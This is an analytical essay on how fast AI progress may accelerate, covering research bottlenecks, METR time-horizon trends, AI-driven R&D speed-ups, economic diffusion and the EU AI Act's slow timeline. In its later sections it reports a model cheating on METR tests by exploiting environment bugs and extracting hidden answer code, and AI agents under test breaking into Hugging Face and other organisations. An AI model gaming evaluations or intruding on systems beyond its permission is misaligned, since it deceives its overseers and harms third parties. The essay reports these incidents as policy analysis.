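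Even a gradual transition might be quick. Christiano estimated that once AI's output was comparable to that of humans, its impact might double in about a year, rather than in weeks. He also imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. Most institutions couldn't keep up. His argument is a reason to expect some warning, but it doesn't imply that the transition will take decades.

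### Bottlenecks inside research

If AI took over most of AI research, the overall speed would depend heavily on whatever it couldn't speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 19 days and is finished about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, only ten times faster than before.

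In general, if a share $p$ of the work goes $s$ times faster, the whole goes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does it 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Further improvements in AI also help less. Once the project takes 19 days, the slow steps take up 10 of them. If AI became ten times faster again, the project would still take 10.9 days, so research would go only 1.7 times faster.

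In AI research, the slow steps include long training runs and experiments that need a lot of computing power. A million AI systems working as researchers might design a million experiments in an afternoon, but their company would still need the chips to run those experiments. The AI systems run on chips too, so the company has to divide its supply between them and their experiments.

People who expect a fast transition can reply that a tenfold speed-up would be enough to produce one. The slow share of the work might also shrink. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, or learn from small models what others learn from large ones. If they needed half as much experimental time, the limit in the example would rise from a tenfold speed-up to a twentyfold one. It is unclear whether extra thought can replace computing power to this extent, and Chan and colleagues treat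 this as one of the main open questions about an intelligence explosion.

Bottlenecks can also make progress more sudden. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest, so research goes ten times faster than before. If a new model then does the people's share ten times faster than they could, research jumps to 100 times its original pace. Christiano doesn't expect a jump like this, because he thinks people will be improving a process's results only modestly by the time they drop out of it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says this isn't a good description of how computers overtook people at Go.

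Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if AI sped up everything except a human gatekeeper, such as the editors of scientific journals. Christiano said that if gatekeepers held back the whole field, his prediction of a gradual acceleration would be wrong. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Bottlenecks caused by habit or rules can disappear suddenly, unlike physical ones, which may last indefinitely.

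### How quickly can AI learn about the physical world?

Many scenarios for a sudden takeover involve new physical technology, such as advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology. An AI might design it quickly, but someone still has to test whether it works. In drug development, making a new compound takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

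In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated how much intelligence speeds up discovery. In the simulation, an agent picks an idea, spends a fixed amount of time testing it, and keeps it if it improves on what the agent already has. Some ideas become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, and the rest never help.

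Intelligence affects only the choice of what to test. With probability $q$, the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction $f$ of the available ideas would work, the agent's chance of picking a good one is $q + (1-q)f$. The more intelligent of two agents therefore finds its next good idea faster by a factor of

$$\frac{q_{\text{high}} + (1-q_{\text{high}})f}{q_{\text{low}} + (1-q_{\text{low}})f}$$

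(Luuk's own symbols are $\beta$ and $r$.) He sets $q$ to 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If half of the ideas would work, the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times faster. As good ideas become very rare, the speed-up approaches $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The formula assumes a fixed pool of ideas, but agents in the simulation use up ideas, so the simulated speed-ups differ somewhat.

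The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries it could. A test on a computer takes one unit of time, and a physical test takes 100.

| Situation | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already available, three duds per real idea | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
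| Digital, little knowledge, nine duds per real idea | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge, nine duds per real idea | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk argues that believers in a fast takeoff face a dilemma. If the remaining discoveries are easy, greater intelligence makes little difference. If they are hard, greater intelligence makes a large difference, but progress still takes a long time because each test in the physical world is slow.

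When the last few steps are easy, a superintelligence provides only a small speed-up because an ordinary agent would also finish soon. But this isn't reassuring if those steps lead to a dangerous technology, which will arrive quickly with or without a superintelligence. Luuk accepts that the main obstacle would then be getting the access and authority to use the knowledge.

The hard case depends on how long each test takes. Adding duds raises the ordinary agent's time from 22 units to 98, but the superintelligent agent's only from 12 to 13. So when tests are quick, a superintelligent agent can have both a large advantage and a short timescale, and the dilemma disappears. This is why Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work. Much of AI research is digital, so his simulations are weak evidence against the software feedback loop. They mainly concern what an AI could do in the physical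 world afterwards.

Even there, the result may not be slow by ordinary standards. The physical discoveries take the superintelligent agent about as long as 10 tests, and the ordinary agent about as long as 88. If a test takes a month, the superintelligent agent finishes in about ten months instead of more than seven years. If a test takes a year, it finishes in about ten years instead of 88. Luuk is arguing against takeoffs that last from minutes to a couple of weeks, and he counts anything from months to years as slow. He would therefore call a ten-month transition slow, even though it would be much too fast for most legislatures to keep up with.

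The ninefold limit comes from the choice of 0.1 and 0.9, and nobody knows where human scientists fall on this scale. Against a weaker agent, with $q$ at 0.009, the physical speed-up is 55. The simulation also keeps the length of a test fixed, whereas a superintelligent AI might invent better instruments or find cheaper substitutes for an experiment. Luuk acknowledges this but points out that someone would also have to develop and check the new methods. Running many tests in parallel would help, but it wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for years, or let anyone start an experiment before getting the earlier result it depends on.

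The approval delays are the part of the simulation most relevant to institutions. In the digital case, they make the superintelligent agent almost five times slower but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower. Amdahl's law applies here too, since the superintelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas and therefore spends most of its time waiting for approval.

### How slowly does technology spread?

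Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think AI will change society over decades because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without escaping human control. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of law reviews, creating a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's presentation of the paper divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals try the products, and adaptation, when people change how they work and live to make the most of them.

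Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. Invention slows down when developers have to learn from the real world. A company that makes self-driving cars, for example, needs experience on real roads, but it can't put many cars on the road until it has shown that the cars are reasonably safe.

Innovation is slow because a model that can do a task isn't yet a product that does it reliably. If an AI gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, it will finish 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. That may be good enough for a demonstration but not for a hospital. Tests of AI models can hide this problem. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, observes that the easiest tasks to test are the least like real professional work, which depends heavily on context.

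Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change their procedures, train their staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in safety-critical areas to lag decades behind what is technically possible.

People who expect a gradual change cite the electrification of factories as their main precedent, because its benefits were delayed by up to four decades. The economist Paul David made this history famous in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which brought only modest gains. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, so that owners could arrange the machines to suit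 the flow of work. That often required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still worked.

Sarma and colleagues have good reasons to warn against assuming that AI will take as long as factory electrification did. Much of that delay came from buildings and heavy machinery, which many uses of AI don't need. Unlike a dynamo, a capable AI could also help firms adopt it, by writing the software that connects it to their systems, training staff and drafting the documents that regulators ask for. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does might need little reorganisation, because firms already know how to take on remote employees. Christiano expects today's AI to be slow to deploy, powerful AI to be quick, and the systems between them to fall somewhere in the middle.

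AI can't remove every delay in this way. Somebody still has to grant licences, even if AI prepares the applications, and decide who pays when it makes a mistake. Yudkowsky, who expects a very fast takeoff, is at least as pessimistic about these delays as Narayanan and Kapoor. He points out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely help.

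But he draws the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that if regulation keeps moderately powerful AI out of the economy, the economy will look normal until someone builds an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators. In his example, a company develops technology that could drive a car perfectly, but the same technology ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Slow diffusion would then remove the warning that Christiano expects from weaker systems.

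The main weakness of the argument from diffusion, when people apply it to safety, is that a model can cause harm before a company releases it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later statement of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, holds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, even if AI begins to improve itself, so policy should concentrate on deployment. But a company can use a model for its own research, with access to its own computers, long before any customer sees it. If the model escapes the company's control or helps to build a much more dangerous successor, the harm doesn't depend on how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt AI.

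*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that AI must therefore resemble earlier technologies. Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect employment and productivity to change gradually, because they depend on what millions of firms do. It is a much weaker reason to expect gradual changes in what AI can do in a laboratory, or in the damage a few people could do with it.

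## What does the record show so far?

By December 2026, events had tested some predictions from both sides. On the fast side, *AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, including that the tasks AI can handle would lengthen at an accelerating rate and that AI would clearly be speeding up AI research by the end of 2026. Among people who expect gradual change, Christiano predicted steady improvement in useful systems, without great leaps. Narayanan and Kapoor expected good test results to lead only slowly to useful work, and the economy to change over decades.

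### How long are the tasks AI can do?

To measure time horizons, METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do the same tasks so it can time them. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. This is an average over very uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

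In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend got steeper, but no single model jumped far above it. According to Kokotajlo, models METR evaluated in early 2026 continued the faster trend.

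It is less clear how much steeper the trend became. Changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January table, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the January figures aren't final.

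An intelligence explosion might show up as a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted much better. But the comparison covered models released up to March 2025, before AI could have contributed much to AI research.

METR then began to run out of difficult tasks. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

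This made it hard to check a prediction that growth would soon slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Companies could expand this training quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but the essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as the training became a large part.

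On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so faster progress in coding may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

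### Do broader measures show a jump?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Neither figure suggests a jump, and the difference between them is weak evidence of any acceleration because it is small and the two versions cover different periods.

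In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb for converting these points into time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both rates are close to METR's trend since 2023.

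A measure that OpenAI published in late 2026 shows a very different pattern of progress. It tracks how well a model predicts text after its main training, but before the company trains it further to follow instructions or reason. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, despite being almost three years apart. The measure then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If the figures are right, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the later stages of training. Ord suspects that the pattern is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a fairly small amount of text.

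Even a real jump in this measure wouldn't necessarily mean a jump in what AI can do. GPT-5.2 was far more useful than GPT-4 despite a similar score. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem in 2021, when they couldn't agree on which curve should be smooth.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November (METR, 2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this estimate, and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

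This goes further than what Anthropic had said publicly. In August, the company reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version of that report, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

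The estimate of a doubling relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from every developer were included. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the change. Alternatively, its competitors may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

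The choice of models also affects whether the curve shows a jump or a steeper trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that, based on public models alone, there was a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster climb, but outsiders can't test those models.

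METR's staff attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen by 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's claim about computing power, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, but it makes the 80% figure doubtful.

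Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

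### How much help would that take?

Doubling the overall pace would take far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, although she didn't work on METR's investigation or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation, like the one in *AI 2027*, starts from the fact that software supplies only part of AI progress. If it supplies half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the pace of software progress has to triple for the overall pace to double. If it supplies two-thirds, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

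Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of research labour. AI would therefore have to multiply research labour by four to nine to make software progress two to three times faster.

The required multiple then grows, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner while the number of human researchers keeps growing at its old rate. Cotra guesses that AI now has to multiply their labour by about 10 to keep progress at double the old pace. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because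 employees put little effort into them, and one person's productivity isn't the same as a whole company's.

Cotra also reasons that AI has to become steadily more helpful just to keep progress at double its earlier pace. An explosion would require AI to improve faster than that, so that progress keeps accelerating, and a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. If AI's contribution only just keeps up, progress will continue at the new pace, and if it falls behind, progress will slow. One year of noisy data isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

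METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the following year. But its staff had little confidence in this finding after changing their minds several times during the investigation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The software feedback loop also has to work without extra people or chips, but Anthropic's research has had more of both. The record therefore supports a large speed-up from AI, but doesn't yet show that the speed-up can sustain itself.

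### What can AI do reliably in a laboratory?

OpenAI has published more detail about the work that AI does in its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares how often coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, succeeded in March and October. From these figures, it is possible to make a rough estimate of OpenAI's time horizons. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, a curve of the kind METR uses has the form

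$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants to fit to the data. The estimates below treat the typical task in each group as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

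The 50% horizon doubles roughly every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Each month has only two data points, so the 80% estimates in particular require a long extrapolation. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work as the agents improved. But Naam also gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. For Google, he finds an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes.

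These horizons are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Naam finds that extrapolating from the Epoch index and METR's tests gives horizons, at an 80% success rate, that are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the work may need as little as a tenth of the time. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with answers that a computer can check.

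Naam's figures are strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can safely delegate, but weaker evidence that AI contributes little. The success rate an agent needs to be useful depends on how easy its work is to check. If a researcher can see within a minute that an attempt has failed, an agent that succeeds half the time may still save hours. But a subtle error in a week-long training run may waste more work than the agent saves.

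OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. In a survey, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep its best coding agents for three months. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models. According to OpenAI's specialists, people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of its recent models. For now, this fits the view that research judgement is a bottleneck, although one researcher doubted that people would keep their advantage for long.

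### Has AI changed the economy?

British firms are adopting AI quickly, but few depend on it. In a government survey, 32% of businesses used at least one AI technology in 2026, up from 16% in 2025. Only 14% considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). Half of the businesses using AI reported higher productivity, but the gains were generally modest. Two-thirds said a lack of skills or knowledge held them back.

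The Bank of England's estimate is similarly small. Firms on its regular business panel thought AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years. The Bank converts this to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year since early 2024 (Heaton 2026, *Half a per cent in three years*). The figure is rough because firms may find it hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes, but they have no obvious reason to play down a technology they chose to buy.

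In an earlier Bank of England survey, firms predicted that AI would add 0.6% a year to productivity over the following three years, more than three times the rate they reported for the past. Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, said that this "is really a lot", according to MNI's *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*. Even so, Haskel has changed his mind since leaving the Bank in 2024 about how fast AI will probably be adopted, and now regards it as a new method of invention as well as a widely useful technology.

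Bloomberg Economics estimates that AI-related activity, such as building data centres and developing models, added 0.45 percentage points to British growth in 2026, about a quarter of the total. IT之家's *彭博测算：AI 贡献英国今年约四分之一经济增长* (2026) reports that most of this still came from making the technology rather than using it. A construction boom can raise output well before customers change how they work, so rapid growth in AI spending isn't evidence of rapid diffusion.

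The doubling in adoption shows that software can spread much faster than electric motors did, as Sarma and colleagues suggested. The small effect on productivity supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that reorganising work takes longer than trying a product. But three years is too short to distinguish a transition lasting several decades from one that speeds up in the 2030s.

### Whose predictions have held up?

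*AI 2027* overestimated how quickly AI would become able to do longer tasks. Its curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that August was only 25 minutes. In tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called this strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential model and couldn't see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year. METR measured no such model in 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The prediction therefore seems to have been wrong by months rather than years, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

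The gap later widened. In the original scenario, AI could complete tasks several months long by late 2026. Naam discusses an optimistic extrapolation from Anthropic's index that gives 30 to 40 hours. He thinks the scenario's estimate was too high by a factor of more than 100 for real research tasks.

*AI 2027* was more accurate about the speed of AI research. In its scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027. If METR and Cotra are right, Anthropic had already reached that pace in October 2026, with models that could only do much shorter tasks than the scenario assumed. Either AI can speed up research before it can manage long projects, or the estimates of the speed-up are too high.

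When Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own forecasts in April 2026, they judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. At that rate, automated coders would arrive in 2028. The 65% figure predates METR's investigation. It is also an average that combines task lengths, where progress was slower than predicted, with research speed, where it may have been faster.

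Some cautious forecasters also made mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Nobody can yet say whether the new dates are right, but such large revisions in one direction suggest that the old forecasts gave too little weight to rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that too few forecasts have known outcomes so far to show which forecasters deserve the most trust.

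Christiano's prediction of steady improvement in commercially useful systems has held up well. Coding agents improved over several years and became valuable before they could replace programmers, as he roughly expected in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been right about the gap between test performance and real work and the small effect on productivity. But rapid capability growth and AI's growing role in research count against versions of the gradual view in which AI progress itself would soon slow.

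The economy's slow response is consistent with both sides' forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted most of the upheaval would come after AI had automated AI research, and Yudkowsky thought the economy might look normal until very late. Britain's growth of about 1.8% in 2026 is far below the 19% a year that would double output in four years, but neither side predicted such fast growth by now. The steeper capability curves are also ambiguous, because they could be the start of a feedback loop that keeps accelerating or a single increase in speed that fades as ideas get harder to find.

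## How quickly can institutions adapt?

Institutions have to respond to AI whether or not its progress keeps accelerating, and responding takes several steps. Someone has to notice a change, and enough people have to agree that it calls for action. A legislature or regulator then writes a rule, an authority hires people who can enforce it, and companies change what they do. Some of these steps can overlap, but a long delay at any of them holds up the whole response.

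*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, measures the result and starts again. Knowing about a risk is often not enough. For example, society took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Responses can stall because the relevant groups don't share an understanding of what to do, because institutions lack money or expertise, or because several countries have to act together.

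Institutions can be too slow even to notice a change. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual assessments.

### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test case because the dates of most steps are public. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. The Act bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. It also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, including frontier models.

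| Event | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| The first bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for most high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2028 | 87 |

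The law took more than three years to write and agree on. The Commission proposed the Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft focused on particular uses of AI. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A slow process can include new developments this way until the text is final, but correcting it after that requires another law.

In 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to the lateness of both the technical standards and the national authorities. Germany had established its national enforcement framework by November 2026,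 more than two years after the Act entered into force, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

The postponement will also have a lasting effect. If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market before December 2027, the duties will cover that model only if the company later changes its design significantly. Public authorities' systems follow a separate rule, but many private employers could keep using older tools that the Act never covers.

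The EU has also been slow to build the capacity to enforce its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to general-purpose models and order their providers to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. But the unit responsible for the most capable models had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to the Croatian news report *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* (tportal).

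Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff when its new enforcement powers began, 38 of them working on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says the office was already adding 38 more people, but according to Soares, those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with the extra staff, the office might be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the policy organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

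The AI Office used its powers within weeks of receiving them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. More than 30 of the companies that received requests had not published the required summaries of their training data, a year after the duty began. Nobody could fine them during that year, so this is some evidence that companies are slow to comply with a rule until an authority can enforce it.

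### How much can AI change while a law is written?

A quantity that doubles every $d$ months grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ in $t$ months. In the 39 months between the proposal and the Act's entry into force, a quantity doubling every 7 months would grow about 48-fold, and one doubling every 4 months about 860-fold.

METR's time horizons doubled roughly every six to seven months from 2019 to 2025, so the first figure is fairly close to what happened while the EU was writing the Act. The second figure applies to a law proposed now, if it takes as long and the faster recent trend continues.

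Time horizons don't measure social impact, so these figures don't mean that AI's effect on society grew 48-fold. At METR's estimated rate since 2023, time horizons grow more than a hundredfold in three years. The firms on the Bank of England's panel thought AI had raised their productivity by half a per cent over about the same period.

How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on what it covers. The Act's ban on social scoring makes equal sense whether an AI can work for a minute or a week. But a rule requiring companies to run one particular safety test might become useless within a year if every new model could pass or recognise the test.

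### Faster responses

Legislatures can act much more quickly when a law requires less of developers. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois with SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, which his company, Anthropic, supported. These laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so legislators don't have to decide in advance how safe a model must be.

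The EU also acted fairly quickly against AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. In January 2026, after such images appeared on the social network X, the Commission began investigating X's AI tool Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It could do so at once because an earlier law, the Digital Services Act, already gave it the power. The Omnibus then added a specific ban, which started to apply on 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). It probably helped that the harm was obvious, the ban was narrow, and a suitable bill was already under negotiation.

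The most prominent test of how quickly institutions can respond came in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

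On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and by 25 September it had announced a broader pause after further incidents. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry less than two months after the attack. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but its investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

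On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court.

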